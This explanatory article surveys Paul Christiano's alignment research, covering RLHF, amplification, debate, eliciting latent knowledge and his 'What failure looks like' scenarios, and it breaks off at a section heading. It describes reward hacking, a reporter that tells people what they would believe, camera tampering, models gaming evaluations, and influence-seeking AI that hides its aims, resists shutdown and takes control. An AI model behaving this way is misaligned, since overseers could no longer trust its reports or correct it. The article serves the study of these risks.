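# Paul Christiano on AI alignment: his research agenda, failure stories and risk estimates

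## Who is Paul Christiano, and what is prosaic alignment?

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, and he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He also made the best-known case for prosaic AI alignment, which means working out how to align advanced AI on the assumption that developers will build it with methods like today's machine learning, without any new insight into intelligence.

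Christiano was writing on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, by 2010, and was doing serious alignment research by 2013. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, mentions several early papers on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, specialises in this area. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He started full-time at OpenAI the same year and later ran its language model alignment team. At the start of 2021 he left to return to theory, and founded ARC. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also served there as a senior technical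 adviser, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He has since gone back to running ARC.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself.

### Trying to do the right thing

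"Alignment" has several meanings, and Christiano uses a narrow one. Under the definition he published in April 2018, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment.

The definition covers motive but not competence. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges, Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. Better information would make it more useful without making it more aligned. An aligned system might also misread an instruction, miss a terrible side effect, or even build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

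The definition also leaves open which goals are worth having. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, objected that this obscures some urgent problems. He argued that a system that sincerely wants to help could still give people power too quickly for their moral judgement to keep up, or persuade them of false moral arguments. Christiano had called the excluded problems much less urgent, but he withdrew the remark because he thought a definition should not quietly settle research priorities. He still wanted a separate term for the problem of an AI's motives, so that people could debate its importance and try to solve it on its own.

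He admitted that the definition is imprecise. Nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a neural network, and the training objective doesn't settle it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are plainly pursuing other goals.

### The argument of 2016

Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment" on 19 November 2016. Morgan S (2026) reprinted it exactly ten years later in a retrospective of the same title. Morgan S described both the essay and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper Christiano co-wrote, as founding texts of the field's empirical research.

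The argument starts from the premise that developers might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, by scaling up known learning algorithms. Christiano put the chance at more than 10%. He thought that someone in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could already have given this cluster of possibilities a 10–20% chance.

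If it happened, he argued, nobody would know how to align the result. The most likely training method was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. RL needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate, and it can't easily calculate "what people want". He gave the example of an automated company trained to maximise profit. While it is weak, its shareholders and the law can control it, and everyone may gain. A much stronger version could outcompete human firms and manipulate governments, and its owners would have no ready way to make it represent their interests. People could agree to use only weaker, handicapped systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

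The essay called for work on alignment to start before AGI exists, because waiting would not help much. Prosaic AGI is by definition built without deep new ideas that might also help solve alignment. Christiano allowed that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but he thought it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. He also argued that knowing the design details in advance would speed up research by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is one in four, researchers who knew the design would work at most four times as fast as those who bet on the best guess.

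MIRI researchers thought that aligning such systems was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that impossibility is very hard to establish, because the claim has to cover every solution anyone might think of. He added that if aligning these systems really were impossible, a convincing demonstration would be useful, because the world would need to coordinate on building something else. He thought things would probably be OK even if prosaic AGI arrived the next day, though he saw an unreasonably high chance that they would not be.

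Ngo, who is critical of the work that followed, writes that events have vindicated Christiano's premise, since AGI is much closer and the field has learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. But he thinks the essay sets up a false choice between prosaic alignment and "understanding intelligence". In his view, Christiano wrote as though such understanding were useful only for building an AI from scratch, when researchers might also use it to align a neural network that somebody else built without it.

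The claim about waiting seems weaker, partly because of what Christiano himself later said. In 2016 he thought the problem was nearly as tractable then as it would be once prosaic AGI was available. By 2023 he expected the great majority of effective safety work to come from people studying systems much closer to being dangerous.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF was the first practical product of this agenda. A video game's score can serve as a reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards scrambling an egg well. People can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgments to train agents. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to watch, so the team trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict what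 people would prefer. The agent then practised with those predictions as its reward.

Three things happen at once. The agent acts, and trains to maximise the predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model adjusts to fit the choices so far. The link between rewards and choices is this formula, in which r_A and r_B are the predicted rewards added up over clips A and B:

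P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. It depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same answer, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. To allow for mistakes, the team assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

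| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to ordinary RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed: better than ordinary RL on Enduro, stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
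| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, with confusion when the background changed |

People remember the backflip, and rightly, since it is unclear how anyone would write a reward formula for one, but the economics mattered as much. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and the agents learned from human judgements on less than 1% of their behaviour. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The evidence was thin in places, because each curve for real human feedback came from a single run and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for the last three rows of the table.

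One failure in the same paper is an early case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. When the team gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same volley over and over. The team fixed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

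Companies now apply the recipe to language models, with people comparing two answers to a request instead of two clips. AI agents now get much of their reward from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than from human judgement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) worries that training agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control.

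Christiano never thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would be enough. Since 2015 he has held that the simplest plausible route to alignment is for people to judge an AI's actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. He already had more ambitious schemes in mind, such as iterated amplification, in which AI helps people judge. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. RLHF was meant to overcome these practical objections.

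### Did RLHF speed up AI more than it made it safe?

Many people who share Christiano's fears think his work on RLHF sped up the arrival of powerful AI. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which he published a few months after ChatGPT appeared, argues that RLHF was not very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method before long anyway. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that holding back would have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

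Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was unpersuaded. In the discussion below the post, he called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed the effect to the chat interface, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. They disagreed less about its size. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion a rise of 2–5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would do more harm than its size suggested, because so much of it would go directly towards AGI.

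The critics have better evidence on the more factual question of whether imitation would have done as well. Ngo points to OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, which on his reading had been trained on good examples. He and Habryka also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which was apparently built without RLHF and became notorious for unhinged replies. RLHF optimises for raters' preferences, so the first comparison is somewhat biased in its favour. Still, the claim that imitation would have done "nearly as well" is hard to defend.

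Ngo also disputes the argument about storing up trouble. He says that progress compounds, as Christiano has long maintained, so earlier work generally makes everything after it happen sooner. Anyone can excuse speeding up one ingredient of AI by assuming that another will hold things back later, and Ngo thinks safety researchers did this for nearly every ingredient in turn.

Accelerating AI by a few weeks could be worthwhile if RLHF brings real progress on alignment, but foolish otherwise. Christiano conceded that most of the benefits he claims for RLHF are not real if the whole approach of training on human judgements cannot work.

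### Will these methods carry over to superintelligence?

MIRI thinks they will not. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. Good behaviour from today's models is only weak evidence against this view. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about later ones.

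Christiano replied in 2023 that the pessimists claim more than they can show. He said that nearly all their arguments apply only to systems somewhere above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. In his view, the arguments make it plausible that a system would fake good behaviour during training, and could justify a probability of 50% but not 90%.

The dispute resumed in November 2026, this time over which careers people should choose. Yair Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) summarizes both sides. Opponents of prosaic work say that companies need reasonably well-behaved models before they can sell them, so alignment research that will not scale speeds the companies up. They say it also reduces the chance of an alarming accident that might persuade governments to stop AI development. Supporters say that the work teaches researchers something and at least lets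 people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced, which can then help with the harder problem.

Halberstadt, a software engineer, accepts the critics' main premise. Five days later, in *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), he wrote that he does not expect current techniques to transfer to superintelligence but still considers the work among the most important there is. Theorists have tried to solve alignment for years without coming close. Meanwhile, AI aligned only by prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis while doing little harm. A model a couple of generations later might solve alignment too, provided that people can trust it enough to use its answer. He doubts that leaving models badly aligned would slow the companies down, because they would find superficial tricks that look fine until they fail disastrously. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked what would follow if prosaic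 alignment already consisted of such tricks. Halberstadt replied that his argument would be moot if the quality of the techniques made no difference to how models behave, but that it obviously does.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a machine can check a proof but not a proposed solution to alignment, which someone has to judge. Christiano saw this difficulty of judging as a weakness of RLHF from the start. He has nonetheless ended up near Halberstadt's position. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published that same month (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving one another.

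## How could people supervise AI that knows more than they do?

RLHF trains a model to produce work that looks good to a person. This works well enough as long as the person can tell good work from bad. Most of Christiano's technical research is about what to do when the person can't. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for this problem of how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are.

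*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person can pick the design that looks better, but may well be wrong. Records of how real transit systems turned out would be a better guide, but each new result takes ten years. Developers usually work around such problems by rewarding something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction. An AI that maximises reported satisfaction may then learn to make things look better than they are, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

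### Iterated amplification

Christiano's main proposal was to give the person AI helpers, and then to use the person's improved answers to train better helpers. The method, iterated amplification, is a loop:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
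4. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer straight away, without the splitting.
5. The new model takes over as the helper, and the person moves on to harder questions.

For the transit system, the person might ask how many people would use each design, what each would cost and what could go wrong. They would then have to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. So the model learns the person's values along with the facts, and nobody has to write those values down as a formula.

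Suppose each question splits into five, and the first model can answer only what a person could answer unaided. After one round, the new model does in a single step what used to take five of those simple answers. After two rounds it replaces 25 of them, after three rounds 125, and after ten rounds nearly 10 million. Nobody has to work through them all, because in each round the person deals with just five answers from the latest model. If all goes well, the final model gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of people would give, though it may reach them by its own shortcuts.

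*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with the help of a model M. The simplest version of the scheme repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Amp(M) changes as M improves, and the training keeps working as long as a person with several copies of M does better than one copy alone.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the loop on five small puzzles:

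| Puzzle | How it splits | Worked examples of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item land after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where it lands after half the repeats, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| What label does the group containing this point have? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
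| How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What do a function's values add up to over every input that fits a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The team compared this with ordinary supervised training, in which the model sees the right answer to every question. Amplification solved all five puzzles almost as quickly, with somewhat more training steps and about twice the computing per question. It needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting in the last column, while supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

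No human took part in the experiments, however. A short hand-written program split up the problems, and the authors say the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. The experiments did show that a model can learn steadily from its own earlier answers without an outside score, which had been in some doubt. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, also learned from its own improved play, but it had an outside score because the rules of the game determined who had won.

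The authors argued that the method would work on real problems by comparing it to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to organise than staff, because they have no careers or office politics and don't need to work at the same time. Splitting a problem among copies also doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

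### Do good intentions survive the splitting?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published a long critique of the scheme in May 2018. He accepted that a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person would be safe, but he didn't expect training to produce one. He argued that a training process powerful enough to reproduce human-level thinking from examples might instead produce a different kind of thinking that gives the same answers on those examples, and the next round would then build on that flaw.

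He also doubted that a system made of trustworthy parts would itself be trustworthy. If thousands of clerks each carried out one instruction of a computer program, every clerk could be honest and the program could still do something terrible that none of them understood. If the clerks took only steps they understood, they might never be able to handle ideas that take too long for any one of them to learn.

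Ordinary mistakes also add up. The three-level example involves 125 simple answers and 31 acts of splitting and combining. If each of these 156 steps is right 99% of the time, and the final answer needs all of them, that answer will be right about one time in five. In the puzzles, accuracy fell slightly with each level because one correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below.

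Christiano agreed that faithful training was the hard part, but replied that the overseer has an advantage in every round because a person with several copies of the model is more capable than the single model they are training. Together they can study its internals and search for inputs that make it misbehave. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version that includes this check, in which Amp(M), a person working with copies of the model M, inspects M whenever the training target changes. For ordinary mistakes, Christiano had suggested asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers. He also thought the copies only had to keep the intention to help, not reproduce human thinking exactly, since a system that wants people to correct it will help them find its remaining faults.

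That last argument depends on overseers noticing a system's faults in time, and a system with the wrong intentions will not help them. The puzzles couldn't test whether overseers would notice, because a model that tracks a shuffled list has no worrying intentions.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei made a related proposal to train two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone could still pick the honest side.

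Debate remains an active line of research, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several 2025 papers on it. But the basic disagreement hasn't changed much. When Irving and Yudkowsky argued about scalable oversight on stage in August 2026 (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed.

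### The guarded diamond

Amplification and debate are both meant to inform people well enough to judge an AI's work. ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about cases where that fails.

The report describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. In one possible future, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect. The AI may well have worked out that the diamond is gone, since it had to model the theft to predict the video, but this knowledge is encoded in internal numbers that nobody can read. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when people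 cannot check the answer.

An obvious approach is to train an extra component, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases where they are sure. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter translates what the AI knows, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

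| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

Collecting more labels of this kind does not help. People can reliably label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters agree. Overconfident labels do harm. If someone marks the third case "yes", training penalises the honest reporter for answering correctly.

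ARC looked for a solution by playing a sort of game. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a plausible situation in which the method would still produce the wrong reporter. A single such situation is enough to reject it.

One proposal was to give the people who write the labels AI assistants, as in amplification, so that they could spot the photograph trick and many subtler ones. The counterexample is that training, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers to improve its predictions, might arrive at a way of predicting the world that people could not discover through science, even with AI help. Some tampering would then depend on facts that the labellers could not understand even with their assistants. In those cases a human simulator would report what the assisted labellers mistakenly believed, and it would still have a perfect training record.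 If this situation is realistic, amplification can't solve the problem on its own.

Another idea was to favour the simpler reporter, assuming that a model of a person's reasoning must be complicated. This might fail for an advanced enough AI. As the AI's model of the world becomes less like a person's, translating it gets harder and may eventually be more complicated than simulating the person, which would make the human simulator the simpler reporter.

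At the start of 2022 ARC invited outsiders to propose better solutions, with prizes of up to $50,000. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Experiments on real models have so far gone better than ARC's worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. So the models still represented the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right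 answers and had planted the errors themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a model that understands things no person does.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC then tried to detect the theft without having to understand it. Normally the AI predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there, but with the photograph in place it makes the same prediction for a different reason. If researchers had an explanation of the normal case in terms of the AI's internal workings, a computer could check whether that explanation also covered a new case, and raise an alarm if it didn't. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection.

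The plan needs an exact definition of an explanation. A mathematical proof would do, but proving anything interesting about a large neural network looks hopeless. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu looked for something looser. They started from a habit that mathematicians already have, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. For two quantities X and Y, the average of the product is then roughly the product of the averages:

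E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Prime numbers show how this works. Near one million, about 7.2% of whole numbers are prime. If a number and the number two above it were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But the two are always both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. A similar argument about multiples of three lowers it to 0.79%. Each argument improves the estimate without proving anything. ARC calls these heuristic arguments. The paper set out what a general algorithm for weighing them should do, and left finding one as an open problem.

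It isn't obvious that good explanations always exist, either. Neyman gave a precise version of this question in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). Suppose a random reversible circuit shuffles strings of 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such cases, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with no such cases has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the check would reject at least 99% of random circuits no matter what explanation was offered. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave in striking ways for no reason that anyone could state, and ARC's approach would face a serious problem.

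### Estimating what almost never happens

Heuristic arguments might also help with behaviour too rare for testing to find. A model that does something catastrophic once in a billion requests would pass almost any test, but the behaviour would eventually occur if the model had enough users. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models and chose words that the models would produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion tries. They measured the true rates by running the models about four billion times, then limited each estimation method to the computing needed for about 65,000 runs.

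One method searched for inputs that led to the rare word and corrected for having looked in the likely places. The other studied the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to extreme cases. Both beat plain random testing, but the search did better. This was a setback for ARC, which was hoping for methods that don't have to find the bad input. A model might misbehave only when it sees the answer to a code that nobody can break, and no search would find that input.

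In 2025 ARC settled on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its internal structure at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC researchers have since done this for very wide networks with random weights, by calculating how the statistics of the network's activity change from layer to layer. But random networks haven't learned anything, and real models are hard to explain because of the structure that comes from learning.

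Trained networks have been much harder to explain, even tiny ones. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small trained networks that he offered to other researchers as a challenge. One of them picks out the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC had explained versions with 10 and 32 adjustable numbers, for shorter lists, but not the full version with 432. Large language models have around a billion times as many. The theory has become clearer since 2021, and more of it can be tested, but it is still very far from any system that people use. In tests of anomaly detection on language models, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

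### What he expected to work in November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the first on what is and isn't working in alignment (AI Safety Foundation, *AI alignment*, 2026). *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in the third he said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This is close to the human simulator problem, because a good result may show only that the model accurately predicted what the evaluator was looking for.

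The approach with the best near-term prospects is for developers to fix the reward hacks they find and build better graders, the programs and AI models that score a system's work during training. This is less ambitious than anything in ARC's theory. According to Patel, Christiano expects this approach to help for the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, he gives any single current approach at most a 50% chance of working. That estimate covers better graders and, taken at face value, the research he runs at ARC.

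## How does he think an AI catastrophe would unfold?

If none of these methods works well enough, people may build AI systems that are more capable than humans and pursue goals nobody intended. Christiano's best-known account of what happens next is his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It describes two ways failure could happen in a world where AI already does much of the work. In one, people gradually lose control because AI is very good at pursuing the wrong measures of success. In the other, some AI systems seek power and hide that they are doing so until nobody can stop them. Christiano expected the two to overlap. He thought real failure would probably look different from the usual picture at the time, in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else.

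### Getting what you measure

Trial and error works well when the results are quick to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't help Bob in the same way when he is trying to figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether he is right. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and Christiano argued that machine learning would widen this gap because it can search through many more strategies.

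For example, citizens want less crime, but a police force can more easily measure complaints and how safe people feel. An AI system trying to improve those numbers might begin by preventing crimes. Eventually it can improve them more by hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing people who might complain.

People would notice some of this, and for a while they would respond with better measures and rules against the worst abuses. But as the system grew more complicated, they would find it too hard to work out what was wrong with a measure. They would hand that job to AI as well, and judge the result by another number. Eventually, millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals would work against any major attempt to fix the system.

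Christiano expected the same thing to happen across society:

| What people want | What AI systems pursue instead | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve their customers | Profit | Companies manipulate customers, capture regulators and steal |
| Wealth that lets investors affect the world | Wealth on paper | Advisers fool investors into thinking they have had an effect |
| Laws that solve real problems | Laws that seem to solve them | People lose the ability to see what the problems are |

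In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers could reasonably argue that the AI systems were no worse than lobbyists or corrupt officials. A country that slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Some readers doubted the slow phase would last long enough to matter. One expected people to use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI risk, thought a half-controlled world would be unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and people who had lost that ability to go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed, writing that if AI had enclosed the sun in energy collectors by 2050, it wasn't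 clear that anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had focused on the slow phase because that was when people could still do something.

### How training could select for influence-seeking

The second half of the essay is about influence-seeking behaviour, which gains or keeps power because power serves whatever goal the system has. Companies obsessed with growth behave this way, as do corrupt bureaucrats. Christiano's argument that training could produce it in AI goes roughly like this:

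1. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and refines the ones that score well.
2. Once models understand the world well enough, the search may come across policies that seek influence.
3. These policies also score well, because doing the job well is a good way for a system to gain influence.
4. The score therefore can't separate them from policies that simply do what the developers wanted.
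5. Extra tests of good behaviour reward systems for looking well behaved, and a capable influence-seeker will learn to look that way.

Suppose training produces 200 high-scoring policies, 100 of which seek influence, and a test exposes 90 of those. The test has helped, because only 10 of the remaining 110 policies seek influence. But the test can't catch those 10, and if developers give more responsibility to whatever passes, those 10 will get it too.

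Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking policies would arise. He was worried partly because many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn to do roughly the right thing while its attempts at scheming are still too clumsy to earn a good score. This helps only up to a point, because if a more capable model still understands its goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score just as much as a slightly better understanding would.

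He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. In the discussion below the essay, however, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

One commenter described an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. If influence-seekers do well in training, the commenter asked, why didn't the boat finish the race to win its developers' trust? Christiano replied that he worried mostly that selection during training would produce influence-seeking directly, and less about a system that starts with a goal and works out that influence would help. That answers the objection, but it makes his argument depend on what training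 selects for, and in 2019 there was little evidence about that.

### The point of no return

At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful, since that is the easiest way to gain influence. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might run off with its investors' money, or a police system might resist being shut down. Such failures could serve as warnings, but Christiano pointed out that if developers get good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm everyone before a very large one.

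Defences would also become harder to trust. To catch an influence-seeker, a defender has to understand something the influence-seeker does not. Once AI systems can outthink people, the defenders must be AI systems, and training may select for influence-seeking in them too.

In Christiano's account, society would eventually depend on so many AI systems that it couldn't recover if a lot of them failed together, which he called a correlated automation failure. A system that had expected people to stop it from grabbing power might then succeed, so its behaviour could change abruptly even though its goals hadn't. He thought such a failure was most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and those would fail in turn. The influence-seeking systems would remain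 afterwards and be too sophisticated to remove.

An AI catastrophe might involve no visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order that nobody carries out. In his December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from taking it back.

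The weakest step is the claim that many systems would turn at once. One commenter argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. World leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but they don't. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power around the same time without strong agreements. The first commenter thought coordination would be difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

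A later commenter fairly complained that Christiano never says in the essay what the failing systems are doing, or whether they need control of the military to make the failure permanent. He had said that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be unlikely, but leaving out these details makes his story hard to test.

### What the story left out

Wei Dai listed several disasters the essay did not cover. AI-powered propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. Groups of people might settle different parts of the universe and use their AI to build terrible societies. AI-run companies might merge until one system controlled a whole economy. AI systems might permanently lock in mistaken versions of human values. A sudden takeover of the traditional kind might still happen too.

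Christiano replied that mergers and sudden progress would make the dangers he described worse without changing their broad outline. He considered the others separate problems, because the essay was only about what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Dai said he had missed that qualification, partly because of a formatting bug, but he still worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only thing to fear from AI.

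Shulman thought readers had misunderstood even the story Christiano did tell. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, and seemed to assume that no robot armies would take control. Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken and that his own wording was partly to blame. He had meant control of the military to be a central example of influence, and he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

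Christiano still didn't want armies at the centre of the story. He expected people to lose control well before machines could defeat a united humanity, and he feared that a story about war would make unity look like a solution. Shulman answered that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that people need to know how the story ends as well as how it begins. Shulman was right, because a reader who thinks the worst outcome is a world of bad advice will not see why Christiano considers the catastrophe irreversible.

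They also disagreed about the slow failure. Christiano thought developers could at least build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having people judge videos of what each action would lead to. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise, so this defence would work until quite late. Two years later, ARC published its diamond puzzle, which is about this kind of tampering. ARC has not found a solution that works in its worst case.

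In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which catastrophe does not require AI systems with hidden ambitions. "Outer" alignment is about whether the training objective captures what people want, and "inner" alignment is about whether the model ends up pursuing that objective. In this story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, and every machine's intentions are a natural extension of its training objective, but those intentions are still wrong. Christiano made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and the catastrophe happens despite that competence. The story works better as a thought experiment than as a forecast. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations in each respect, and he thought the machines' straightforward intentions were among its least realistic features.

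### Danger inside an AI company

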